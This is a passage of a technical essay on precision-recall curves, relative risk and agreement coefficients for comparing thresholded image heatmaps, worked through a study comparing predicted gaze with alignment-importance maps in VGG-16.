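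Swapping the roles of the maps swaps precision and recall for a given pair of sets, but the reverse curve is not the original with its axes swapped. The reverse curve fixes A's set and varies B's, so most of its points come from pairs of sets that aren't used in the original curve.

### The shape of the curve under percentile cuts

Percentile cuts set s and t in advance, and this restricts the curve a good deal. Dividing one formula by the other gives

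precision/recall = t/s,

so each predictor threshold has its own straight line, or ray, from the origin. With t = 0.20 and s = 0.10, precision is twice recall in every image, and the overlap only determines how far out along the ray the point lies. At any one pair of cuts, therefore, precision and recall carry the same information, and a paper that reports both has reported one result. The ray also makes averaging easy. The mean over many images stays on it, and pooling all the pixels into one large table gives the same mean.

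**Unrelated maps.** If the predictor's set has no relation to the target, a fraction t of its pixels will fall in the target's set on average. Precision is then t at every threshold and recall is s, so the curve is a flat line at height t. (Two maps that both favour the middle of the frame will lie above this line even when they have no image-specific relation.)

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller set, so recall can't exceed s/t when s is below t, and precision can't exceed t/s when s is above t. Two maps that rank the pixels identically reach both limits. As s grows, precision stays at 1 until s = t, where recall also reaches 1. After that, recall stays at 1 and precision falls as t/s, so the curve runs along the top of the plot and then straight down the right-hand side.

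**Opposite rankings.** If the predictor ranks the pixels in exactly the reverse order, the sets share nothing until the predictor has used up all the pixels outside the target. But a predictor that has reached recall r must already have some precision, because the image contains only so many wrong pixels to keep. The lowest possible value is

tr/(1 − t + tr).

With t = 0.4 and recall of 0.5, the lowest possible precision is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) were the first to describe the unreachable part of the plot below such minimums, in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. They showed that its size depends only on the share of positives, which for two heatmaps is t.

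At the right end, the predictor keeps everything, so every curve finishes at recall 1 and precision t. At the left end, it keeps nothing, so precision is 0/0. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the curve can start at any precision between 0 and 1, depending on how often the highest scores belong to the target.

### Predicted gaze and the alignment-importance heatmaps

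Truong and colleagues drew a curve for each of their four heatmap cuts, t = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each curve has 50 points, one for each saliency cut. The saliency percentiles are all odd and the heatmap percentiles are all even, so the two sets at a point are never exactly the same size. For t = 0.4, the closest saliency cuts keep 39% and 41%.

With the heatmap thresholded at the 60th percentile and the strictest saliency thresholds, Truong and colleagues report high precision for animals and somewhat lower precision for the other categories, "with values ranging from 0.6 to 0.8". It is unclear whether that range covers all six categories or only the five besides animals. Looser saliency thresholds raised recall and gradually lowered precision. At the 90th percentile, predicted gaze identified the heatmap's pixels poorly in every category except animals. Truong and colleagues conclude that,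 except for animals, saliency maps couldn't predict the heatmaps with good precision and recall, particularly at the higher heatmap thresholds. These results are for VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the version trained on Ecoset gave a very similar pattern.

Unrelated maps would have a precision of 0.4 in the first analysis, so the observed 0.6 to 0.8 is 1.5 to 2 times chance, and the maximum precision of 1 would be only 2.5 times chance. Recall is also very low at these points because the strictest cut keeps only 1% of the pixels. It equals precision × 0.01/0.4, which is between 0.015 and 0.02.

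By the fourth analysis, the chance level has fallen to 0.1. A precision of 0.3 would be below chance at the 60th percentile, equal to it at the 70th and three times chance at the 90th. Arithmetic also dictates that precision at a given saliency cut can only fall or stay level as the heatmap's threshold rises, for any image and any pair of maps. The heatmap's top 10% lies inside its top 40%, so the same salient pixels can't overlap more with the smaller set than with the larger one.

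To compare the four analyses, it helps to know how far precision would fall if only t changed. The false positive rate is the fraction of the pixels outside the target that the predictor keeps. Precision depends on it as follows:

precision/(1 − precision) = t/(1 − t) × recall/(false positive rate).

Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate the effect by removing a random half of the positive examples from a test set. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision falls. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to adjust precision from one share of positives to another. Applied to the range that Truong and colleagues report, the adjustment gives these values:

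| Heatmap cut | Chance precision (t) | Equivalent of 0.6 at the 60th | Equivalent of 0.8 at the 60th | Highest multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 70th percentile | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| 80th percentile | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 90th percentile | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10 |

A precision between 0.2 and 0.4 at the 90th percentile would thus be as good as 0.6 to 0.8 at the 60th, although it looks much worse on the plot. The equivalence isn't exact for heatmaps, because raising the cut removes the target's lowest-scoring pixels instead of a random selection, but this makes the adjusted values a useful benchmark. If the curve at the 90th percentile is above them, predicted gaze agrees better with the core of the heatmap than with its wider area. If it is below them, the agreement is mostly at the edges. Raw precision can't separate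 these cases, so I would treat the claim that prediction gets worse at higher heatmap thresholds as unproven.

The fruits curve dips at its left-hand end, where the saliency cut is strictest, and precision is highest at somewhat looser cuts. Truong and colleagues take this to mean that the most salient points aren't always the best predictors of the heatmap. They may be right, but a few images could produce the same dip. The strictest cut keeps about 502 pixels, roughly the area of two cells in VGG-16's 14×14 grid. Predicted gaze is smooth, so these pixels probably form one or two compact patches, each of which tends to lie either wholly inside the heatmap's set or wholly outside it. Precision for a single image is then close to 1 or 0, and the average over 120 images is roughly the share of images in which the patch lands inside. If it lands outside in five more images, the average falls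 by about 0.04. Listing the images responsible for a dip is a quick check before interpreting it.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. A common way to calculate this is average precision, which weights each precision by the gain in recall since the previous threshold:

average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall at the k-th threshold and recall starts from zero. For the six rows of the grid example, the sum is 0.46.

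The same calculation works for explanations of text. In *SCENE*, Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) compared word scores from explanation methods with the words people had marked as important in film reviews. They computed average precision for each review and took the mean over reviews.

Measuring the area under straight lines drawn between the points is less reliable. On the grid, A's top 10 pixels have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.30, and its top 70 have a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.90. A straight line between these points gives a precision of 0.43 at a recall of 0.60. But if the 12 additional shared pixels are spread evenly among the 60 added pixels, A reaches that recall at its top 40 pixels, of which 12 are shared, so the precision is 0.30. The error is small when thresholds are close together, as in Truong and colleagues' study, and large when a researcher tries only a handful.

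The area also depends on t. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the share of positives as its baseline, so unrelated maps have an area of about 0.4 when the target keeps 40% of the pixels and 0.1 when it keeps 10%. Even exactly opposite rankings have some area, because of the unachievable region. It comes to

1 + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)/t,

which is 0.23 for t = 0.4 and 0.05 for t = 0.1. An area of 0.35 is therefore worse than chance for one target and far better than chance for the other. This is a problem for any average over items with different values of t. People presumably mark a larger share of the words in some reviews than in others, so a mean over reviews combines scores with different chance levels. Percentile cuts avoid the problem within one analysis, since t is the same for every image, but areas from the 60th- and 90th-percentile analyses still aren't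 comparable.

Subtracting the lowest possible area and dividing by the remaining range gives the worst ranking a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. A random ranking's score still depends on t, rising from 0.05 at t = 0.1 to 0.22 at t = 0.4. The formula (area − t)/(1 − t) is usually more helpful for heatmaps because it gives a random ranking 0 and a perfect match 1 for every target.

Flach and Kull (2015) proposed a more thorough change, replacing both axes with "gains". In the notation used here, the formulas that Siblini et al. give are

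precision gain = (precision − t)/((1 − t) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − t)/((1 − t) × recall).

A precision equal to t has a gain of 0, and a precision of 1 has a gain of 1. The gain also adjusts for t automatically, so a precision of 0.6 with t = 0.4 and a precision of 0.2 with t = 0.1 both have a gain of 0.56. *meval* (2025) notes that straight lines between points are valid on these axes. This statistical toolbox includes new code for computing the area, because the original code had several known faults and had not been maintained for years.

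The drawback for heatmaps is that recall below t has a negative gain, and the area leaves negative gains out. Since recall can't exceed s/t, a predictor's set counts only if s is at least t². With t = 0.4, that excludes every set smaller than 16% of the image, including all the strict cuts at which Truong and colleagues found a precision of 0.6 to 0.8. Siblini et al. also found gains hard to use when positives are very rare, as in fraud detection with 0.3% positives, because nearly all the gains are then close to 1. Even with a target of 5%, precisions of 0.25 and 0.50 have gains of 0.84 and 0.95.

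No single area measure suits every purpose. The curve itself, drawn with a horizontal line at t, shows the chance level and the thresholds at which two maps agree.

### The origin in salient-object detection

Computer-vision researchers used precision-recall curves on maps of this kind well before they compared explanations with gaze. *Salient Object Detection* (Borji, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) traces the practice to a change in the task. Early saliency models predicted where people look, and researchers checked them against fixations. Liu and colleagues, and then Achanta and colleagues, redefined the task as separating the salient object from its background, so a model's map now had to predict a binary outline of the object.

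A benchmark from the same group, by Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2015), shows the standard procedure. They tested 41 models on seven collections of images. They scaled each map to whole numbers from 0 to 255, cut it at every value, and computed precision and recall against a person's outline of the object. Cutting by value makes s vary between images, and t varies with the size of the object. Points from the same threshold therefore don't share a ray, and the chance level changes from image to image. Borji and colleagues remark that high precision becomes very easy to reach on images with large, central objects.

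They also combine the two measures into an F-measure,

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall/(β² × precision + recall),

with β² = 0.3 to give precision more weight. Their reason is that anyone can get a recall of 1 by marking the whole image. On the grid, F is 0.49 when A predicts B and 0.34 when B predicts A. If the sets are equal in size, F is simply q, whatever the value of β. The benchmark summarises a curve by its highest F, and this has a chance level of its own. Marking the whole image gives an F of 0.46 when t = 0.4 and 0.13 when t = 0.1.

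Borji and colleagues object that all these measures ignore true negatives, the pixels that both the map and the outline leave out. In their view, this favours models that find the salient pixels but fail to reject the background. Enlarging the grid by 100 pixels that belong to neither set leaves precision at 0.6 and recall at 0.3. But the target now fills 10% of the image instead of 20%, so the same precision is six times chance instead of three.

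The objection matters less under percentile cuts, because anyone who knows the two kept shares and the precision can fill in the whole 2×2 table, including the pixels in neither set. Truong and colleagues still added relative risk, partly because it also uses the non-salient pixels. Borji and colleagues' own remedy was the mean absolute difference between the map and the outline, both scaled to 0–1. This measure makes sense for a map whose values represent the probability that a pixel belongs to an object, but it would be hard to interpret for predicted gaze and alignment importance, which have unrelated units.

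Another option is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is about 0.5 by chance for any t, which makes it easier to compare across targets. But the ROC curve can hide differences that matter when the target is small. Suppose the target fills 5% of the image and two predictors both have a recall of 0.5, with false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.05. Their points are close together on an ROC plot, but their precisions are 0.57 and 0.34. Borji and colleagues found two models with similar ROC curves but clearly different precision-recall curves. They based their main conclusions on precision and recall.

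### What precision and recall show separately

IoU and F each give one number, so they can't distinguish a set that is too small from one that is too large. Boggust and colleagues built their Shared Interest method around this distinction. They compare the pixels that matter to a classifier with a region a person has marked, and they call precision "saliency coverage" and recall "ground truth coverage". The classifier's pixels are a subset of the marked region when precision is 1, a superset when recall is 1, and disjoint from it when both are 0.

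Combining these cases with whether the classifier was right gives eight patterns. The examples are photographs from ImageNet.

| Overlap with the human region | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly all of a trailer truck | Confuser: a moped, classified as a motor scooter |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset: only a tractor's tyre | Insufficient subset: the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart |
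| High recall, low precision | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a truck and the field beside it, classified as a harvester |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped |

High precision can be misleading, as in the shopping cart example. The human region was a rectangle around the cart that included the dogs' faces, so precision was high even though the network was using the wrong object.

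These patterns helped a dermatologist evaluate a melanoma classifier with Boggust and colleagues. The dermatologist was interested in images with high recall and low precision, where the model used the lesion and some surrounding skin, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. Without that knowledge, these images might have looked like errors. Images with high precision and low recall caused some concern because the model was ignoring parts of the lesion with meaningful signs of cancer. In many of the disjoint cases, the model relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts, which led the dermatologist to say, "I would discard the model." A single average IoU would have combined all these cases into one number.

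Reading precision and recall this way requires sets whose sizes can vary. Boggust and colleagues compared the top five segments from LIME with regions of any size. With percentile cuts, the researcher fixes the sizes of both sets in advance. If the predictor keeps 5% and the target 20%, recall can't exceed 0.25, so it will be low however well the maps agree. If both keep 5%, precision and recall are equal, and neither set can be a proper subset of the other.

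Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, later applied the approach to 195 ImageNet classifiers. They averaged IoU and Pointing Game scores over many images instead of computing precision and recall separately. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel lies in the human region, which is the precision of a one-pixel set, at the far left of the curve. The two scores ranked the classifiers similarly (rank correlation 0.90), so either is probably adequate for ordering models.

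Average IoU depended heavily on the explanation method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with GradCAM. Bang and colleagues advise against comparing scores across methods. Another reason not to is that they thresholded the gradients at one standard deviation above the mean and GradCAM at 0.5, so some of the gap may come from the sizes of the resulting sets. Classifiers with high accuracy could have low alignment, and vice versa. Alignment on ImageNet didn't predict how well a classifier transferred to another set of images.

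One of their smaller experiments shows that IoU can't distinguish an explanation that covers too much from one that misses most of its target. They added a 5×5 square to pictures of handwritten digits, with a colour that gave away the digit, and trained a network that learned to rely on it. The top pixel was in the square in 93.7% of images, but average IoU with the square was only 0.222. An explanation of 113 pixels that contained the whole square would have that IoU, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.22. So would one of 25 pixels that shared about 9 with the square, with precision and recall both near 0.36. Reporting precision and recall would have shown which case was closer to the actual result.

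The Pointing Game score depends on t, like any other precision. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to detect smiles, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%, and scored them against several parts of the face. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of images for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. Against the region labelled "skin", all three scored above 99%. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the region's size, since it surrounds the smaller features and will contain the top pixel almost wherever it falls on the face.

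## Computing relative risk and averaging it over images

Relative risk (RR) divides one probability by another. The first is the chance that a pixel is in the target's set if it is in the predictor's set, and the second is that chance if it is not. If the sets share a fraction h of the image, and the predictor and target keep shares s and t,

RR = (h/s) ÷ ((t − h)/(1 − s)).

The first term is precision. The second is the fraction of pixels outside the predictor's set that are in the target's set. If the two are equal, RR is 1, and knowing whether a pixel is in the predictor's set doesn't help predict whether it is in the target's.

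Relative risk comes from epidemiology, where the rows of the 2×2 table are people with and without some exposure and the columns are people with and without a disease. Columbia University's *Risk Ratio (Relative Risk)* gives the formula as [a/(a+b)]/[c/(c+d)], where a and b are the numbers of exposed people with and without the disease, and c and d are the same numbers for unexposed people. To apply it to heatmaps, Truong and colleagues treat salience as the exposure and comparison relevance as the disease. The analogy applies only to the arithmetic, since nobody thinks that predicted gaze makes a pixel matter for comparison.

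Jerome Cornfield, a biostatistician who studied tobacco and lung cancer in the 1950s, did much to establish relative measures. According to Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, the convention of using relative measures to judge causes and absolute measures to judge impact goes back to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues. Cornfield thought both had a purpose, according to *Relative risk reduction*. The absolute counterpart of RR is the risk difference, which subtracts the second probability instead of dividing by it. It is useful below because it behaves quite differently from RR when the threshold changes.

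The term "relative risk" can cause confusion. Teaching material from the University of Washington uses it for either a risk ratio or a rate ratio, and Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2013), in *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Association*, advise against it as imprecise. For heatmaps it always means the ratio of two proportions of pixels, so "risk ratio" would be safer.

### Relative risk on the grid

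On the 100-pixel grid, A keeps 10 pixels, B keeps 20, and they share 6. With A as the predictor, 6 of its 10 pixels are in B's set, as are 14 of the other 90:

RR = (6/10)/(14/90) = 0.600/0.156 = 3.86.

With B as the predictor, 6 of its 20 pixels are in A's set, as are 4 of the other 80:

RR = (6/20)/(4/80) = 0.30/0.05 = 6.0.

The overlap is the same in both directions, but RR is about 56% higher in the second. The two directions also have different ranges. If A's whole set lay inside B's, RR with A as the predictor would reach its maximum of 1/(10/90) = 9. With B as the predictor, RR would be infinite, because none of A's pixels would lie outside B's set and the denominator would be zero.

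Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2×2 tables*, lists symmetry as a basic requirement for a measure of association, and notes that asymmetric measures occur where one variable can serve as a standard. Neither heatmap in a comparison is a standard, so anyone who computes RR from sets of different sizes should report it in both directions.

The odds ratio avoids the problem because it is the same in both directions. It divides the odds of being in the target's set for the predictor's pixels by the same odds for the other pixels, which on the grid gives (6 × 76)/(4 × 14) = 8.1. But it is harder to put into words. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example from a malaria trial, in which 73.8% of people with a fever took a test when it was subsidised and 51% did when it was not. The RR is 1.45, so people with the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to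 take the test. The odds ratio is 2.7, but this does not mean they were 2.7 times as likely to take it.

Epidemiologists often use the odds ratio to approximate RR when a disease is rare, as *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* explains. The disease must also be rare among the exposed, so a target that keeps only 5% of the pixels doesn't guarantee a good approximation. If both heatmaps keep 5% of their pixels and half the predictor's kept pixels are in the target's set, the odds ratio is 37 and the RR is 19.

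### Two maps cut at the same percentage

Truong and colleagues always cut both maps at the same percentage for this measure, which makes the algebra much simpler. Call the common kept share p. The overlap fraction q is then both precision and recall, and the sets share h = qp of the image. The target has p − qp = p(1 − q) of the image left over, spread among the 1 − p that the predictor didn't keep. Therefore

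RR = q ÷ [p(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)).

Swapping the maps changes nothing in this formula, so at equal shares RR is symmetric after all. It also splits into two factors:

RR = [(1 − p)/p] × [q/(1 − q)].

The first factor depends only on the percentage of pixels the researcher chose to keep. It is 19 when both maps keep 5%, 9 at 10% and 5.67 at 15%. The second factor is the overlap odds, the number of shared pixels divided by the number of unshared pixels in either set. When two maps share half their top pixels, these odds are 1, so the relative risk equals the first factor.

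| Overlap fraction q | RR at 5% | RR at 10% | RR at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 9 | 5.67 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 27 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 171 | 81 | 51 |
| 0.95 | 361 | 171 | 108 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

An RR of 9 can therefore mean an overlap of about 0.32 if the maps kept 5% of their pixels, or about 0.61 if they kept 15%, so RR is hard to interpret unless the cut is reported with it.

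The table also shows that RR rises faster as overlap increases, so most of its range covers pairs of maps that are already nearly identical. At 5%, increasing the overlap from 0.25 to 0.50 adds about 13 to RR, while increasing it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 190.

### Several measures, one piece of information

Once both kept shares are fixed, the shared fraction determines the whole 2×2 table, so every measure computed from the table is a function of it. *On similarity coefficients for 2×2 tables and correction for chance* (Warrens, 2008) shows that, for given row and column totals, the coefficients in a large family are all linear functions of the observed agreement. They therefore differ only in zero point and scale.

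Cohen's kappa, a measure that psychologists devised for comparing two raters, belongs to this family. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives its general form as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here includes the pixels that both maps leave out. With both maps at 5% and an overlap of 0.5, the maps agree on 95% of the image, which sounds excellent until one works out that unrelated sets of that size would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47. In general, the observed agreement at equal shares is 1 − 2p(1 − q) and the chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², from which

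κ = (q − p)/(1 − p).

This is q rescaled so that independence gives 0 and complete overlap gives 1. At equal shares, the risk difference and the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two maps of zeros and ones) have the same formula. The Dice coefficient, twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes, is q. IoU is a nonlinear function of q, equal to q/(2 − q).

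The values below are for two maps that keep 5% each.

| Measure | q = 0.25 | q = 0.50 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall and Dice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, phi and risk difference | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Relative risk | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 37 | 225 |

All these measures rise together, so they rank a set of images in the same order. Publishing five of them for one image gives no more information than publishing one. If precision and RR both show high agreement for an image, the second figure isn't independent support for the first.

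With unequal shares there is still only one free number, but the measures no longer match as closely. On the grid, Dice is 0.40, kappa is 0.31 and phi is 0.33. Kappa can't reach 1 because A's set is too small to fill B's. Its highest possible value is 0.62, and dividing kappa by that gives a coefficient called Loevinger's H, which is 0.5 here. Counting pixels gives the same answer, because A and B share 6 pixels, halfway between the 2 that unrelated sets would share on average and the maximum of 10.

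This equivalence depends on the researcher fixing the shares exactly. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, generated 100,000 pairs of random binary lists for each of 15 pairs of base rates, their term for the share of ones in a list. They found six small groups of coefficients that correlated perfectly within each group at every pair of base rates. Dice and simple agreement were in different groups, although by Warrens's result they should correlate perfectly if the shares are constant, presumably because the shares in the random lists varied a little around the stated rates. Brusco and colleagues also sorted the coefficients into two clusters, and the clusters when both base rates were 10% had almost nothing in common with those when both were 50%. The choice of coefficient can therefore matter a good deal for maps cut by value instead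 of by percentile.

### The argument about non-salient pixels

Truong and colleagues added RR to their precision-recall curves partly because it "also quantifies joint distributions within the non-salient pixel set". Its denominator is indeed the share of non-salient pixels that are comparison-relevant, but at a fixed cut, the numerator determines the denominator.

The top 5% of a 224×224 map is about 2,509 pixels. Suppose 1,254 of the salient pixels are also comparison-relevant. The comparison heatmap has 2,509 relevant pixels, so the other 1,255 must be non-salient, which is 2.6% of the 47,667 non-salient pixels. For a single image, RR therefore adds no information beyond precision once the cuts are known.

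The precision-recall curves already show the overlap at 10%, or very nearly, because the analysis with the heatmap cut at the 90th percentile includes saliency cuts that keep 9% and 11%. The comparison at 5% adds information because none of the four curves uses such a strict heatmap cut. That information comes from the new threshold, and precision at 5% would have provided it too.

The remark would be right for maps that keep a different share of each image. Suppose a predictor keeps 10% of each of two images and has a precision of 0.6 in both. If the target keeps 20% of the first image and 10% of the second, RR is 3.86 in the first and 13.5 in the second. Precision alone would not show that the second target was harder to hit because it was smaller.

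### The relative risks in the running example

For each category, Truong and colleagues give the mean RR over images, followed by a ± figure.

| Category | Ecoset, 5% | Ecoset, 10% | Ecoset, 15% | ImageNet, 5% | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30.8 ± 32.1 | 17.0 ± 18.3 | 12.7 ± 11.0 | 28.2 ± 34.2 | 14.9 ± 11.5 | 11.4 ± 8.2 |
| Transportation | 7.8 ± 11.5 | 5.8 ± 7.0 | 5.2 ± 6.5 | 6.4 ± 7.8 | 5.6 ± 5.8 | 5.3 ± 5.2 |
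| Fruits | 9.9 ± 18.5 | 7.4 ± 10.9 | 6.2 ± 9.2 | 9.9 ± 21.4 | 6.6 ± 11.4 | 5.4 ± 8.2 |
| Furniture | 6.1 ± 10.3 | 5.1 ± 6.2 | 4.5 ± 4.8 | 6.5 ± 12.0 | 5.2 ± 6.5 | 4.6 ± 4.5 |
| Various | 17.3 ± 27.4 | 10.2 ± 11.0 | 8.7 ± 8.9 | 14.4 ± 31.4 | 8.2 ± 9.9 | 6.7 ± 7.2 |
| Vegetables | 6.4 ± 10.7 | 4.9 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 4.2 | 7.1 ± 14.7 | 5.0 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 4.2 |
| All images | 13.0 ± 22.1 | 8.4 ± 11.7 | 6.9 ± 8.4 | 12.1 ± 23.8 | 7.6 ± 9.6 | 6.2 ± 6.9 |

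Truong and colleagues conclude that comparison-relevant areas are much more likely to be salient than not, at all three thresholds and for both versions of the network. They also find that RR is highest for animals and lowest for vegetables. The first finding is clear in every column. The second holds at 10% and 15%, but at 5% the lowest mean is for furniture with the Ecoset network and for transportation with the ImageNet one. The low categories have such similar values that their order probably means little.

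The paper describes these results as consistent with the precision-recall curves, where animals also had the best results. The two analyses were almost certain to agree, since both use the same maps and count the same kind of overlap.

The paper doesn't explain the ± figures, but they appear to be standard deviations over images. Combining the spread within the six categories with the spread between their means gives 22.1, 11.7 and 8.4 for the three Ecoset columns, which exactly match the bottom row. If so, every category's standard deviation at 5% is greater than its mean. RR can't be negative, so values with a mean of 30.8 and a standard deviation of 32.1 can't be spread evenly around the mean. Many images must be well below it, with a few far above.

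### What goes wrong when relative risks are averaged

When both maps are cut at 5%, two images that each have an overlap of 0.5 both have an RR of 19, so their mean RR is 19. If the overlap is instead 0.05 in one image and 0.95 in the other, the RRs are 1 and 361, and the mean is 181. The mean overlap is 0.5 in both cases, so the mean RR is more than nine times as high in the second case only because the overlap differs between the images.

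This happens because RR is a convex function of q (its curve bends upwards), so an image that gains some overlap raises the mean RR by more than an image that loses the same amount lowers it. IoU is also convex, but much less so, and the same two pairs of images have mean IoUs of 0.33 and 0.47. Kappa and Dice are straight-line functions of q at equal shares, so their means depend only on the mean overlap.

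A single image with a very high RR can dominate the mean. If two thresholded heatmaps share 2,508 of their 2,509 pixels, RR is about 47,600, which would add almost 400 to the mean of a 120-image category. If they share all 2,509, RR is infinite, and so is the mean of any collection that includes the image.

Truong and colleagues don't explain how they would treat an infinite value, and they may never have encountered one. With 120 images, a mean of 30.8 and a standard deviation of 32.1, no single value can be above about 380, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.95. So either no animal image exceeded that overlap with the Ecoset network, or the calculation left out or capped the values for any that did.

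Less extreme images still have a lot of influence on the mean. A fruit image with an overlap of 0.9 has an RR of 171 at 5%, so it contributes 1.4 to the category's mean of 9.9, while an image with an overlap of 0.25 contributes 0.05.

Zeros distort an ordinary mean less, because RR can't go below 0. Truong and colleagues show two images where RR is 0 because the top pixels of the two maps don't overlap. In one, a monkey's face is highly salient but isn't important for alignment. In the other, the salient area of a truck is a banner of colourful peppers, while the heatmap highlights the wheels. For images of a bison and a crane, the two maps agree strongly at all three cuts.

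### Converting mean relative risk back to overlap

For one image, the equal-share formula can run in reverse:

q = RR/(RR + k), where k = (1 − p)/p.

Putting a mean RR into this formula doesn't return the mean overlap. Because of the convexity, it returns a value that the mean overlap can't exceed, and that it equals only if every image has the same overlap. With the Ecoset network, the means for all images are 13.0, 8.4 and 6.9, so the mean overlap is at most

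- 13.0/(13.0 + 19) = 0.41 at 5%
- 8.4/(8.4 + 9) = 0.48 at 10%
- 6.9/(6.9 + 5.67) = 0.55 at 15%.

The standard deviation puts a floor under the mean overlap as well. For a given mean M and standard deviation D, the mean overlap is lowest when some images have no overlap and all the others have the same RR. That gives

lowest mean overlap = M/(M + D²/M + k).

For animals at 5%, the lowest value is 30.8/(30.8 + 33.5 + 19) = 0.37. Reaching it would require an unusual category, with no overlap in about half the images and an overlap of 0.77 in the rest. The real figure is between 0.37 and 0.62. Applying both limits to all the Ecoset results gives the following ranges, assuming that the ± figures are standard deviations and that no images are missing.

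| Category | Mean overlap at 5% | At 10% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.37–0.62 | 0.37–0.65 | 0.46–0.69 |
| Transportation | 0.18–0.29 | 0.25–0.39 | 0.27–0.48 |
| Fruits | 0.16–0.34 | 0.23–0.45 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.14–0.24 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Various | 0.22–0.48 | 0.33–0.53 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Vegetables | 0.15–0.25 | 0.21–0.35 | 0.29–0.42 |
| All images | 0.19–0.41 | 0.25–0.48 | 0.30–0.55 |

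Unrelated sets would have mean overlaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and every category is above that level even at the bottom of its range. The animals' lead is also fairly secure. At 5%, their mean overlap is higher than that of fruits, transportation, vegetables and furniture wherever the true values lie within their ranges, though it could be lower than that of the "various" category.

The order of the other categories is less certain. With the ImageNet network at 5%, fruits have a higher mean RR than transportation (9.9 versus 6.4), but the range for the mean overlap is 0.13 to 0.34 for fruits and 0.18 to 0.25 for transportation. Transportation could therefore have the higher mean overlap, with a few images in which the maps nearly coincide raising the mean RR for fruits.

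The ranges also affect comparisons between columns. Mean RR for all images falls from 13.0 at 5% to 6.9 at 15%, even though the mean overlap odds rise. Each image's RR is k times its overlap odds, so if every image had kept the same overlap at the looser cuts, the mean would have dropped from 13.0 to 6.2 at 10% and 3.9 at 15%. The study's means are 8.4 and 6.9. Dividing the means by k gives mean overlap odds of 0.68 at 5%, 0.93 at 10% and 1.22 at 15%. The fall in RR therefore doesn't show that the two maps agree best on their very highest pixels, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that it does.

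This doesn't prove that agreement grows stronger as the cuts loosen, because larger sets overlap more by chance and mean odds, like mean RR, are sensitive to a few high values. But the fall in RR comes from the factor k, which the researcher sets by choosing the cut, so it isn't evidence of weaker agreement.

### Better ways to average

Five made-up images show how much the choice of average matters. In each image, both maps keep 5% of the pixels. The overlaps are 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, which give relative risks of 0, 4.75, 8.1, 28.5 and 361.

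| Summary of the five images | RR | Overlap with that RR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the relative risks | 80.5 | 0.81 |
| Median of the relative risks | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Mean of the logarithms, with 0.5 added to each cell | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| RR from the pooled counts | 13.2 | 0.41 |

The simplest remedy is to average the overlap q itself, which gives 0.41 here. q is never infinite, every image has the same weight, and the result is the average share of top pixels that the maps have in common. The mean kappa follows directly from it. However, the chance level of q changes with the cut, so the kept share has to be reported with the mean. A histogram of q over images is even better, because a mean of 0.41 could come from moderate overlap on every image or from a mixture of near-perfect matches and complete misses.

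**Medians.** RR always rises with q, so the image with the median overlap also has the median RR. With an odd number of images, the median overlap converts exactly to the median RR, and with an even number the difference is usually small. Infinite values don't make the median infinite unless about half the images have one. Truong and colleagues used medians elsewhere in the same paper to summarise the correlation between the Ecoset and ImageNet heatmaps, and could easily have added a median RR. The drawback of a median is that it doesn't reflect how far the other images are from it. In the example, it would be the same if the best image had an overlap of 0.61.

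Statisticians often take logarithms of ratios before averaging them. Warrens mentions that some prefer the logarithm of the odds ratio because its standard error has a simple formula. For RR at equal shares, the logarithm makes the scale symmetric around an overlap of one half, so averaging the logarithms for overlaps of 0.05 and 0.95 gives back an RR of 19.

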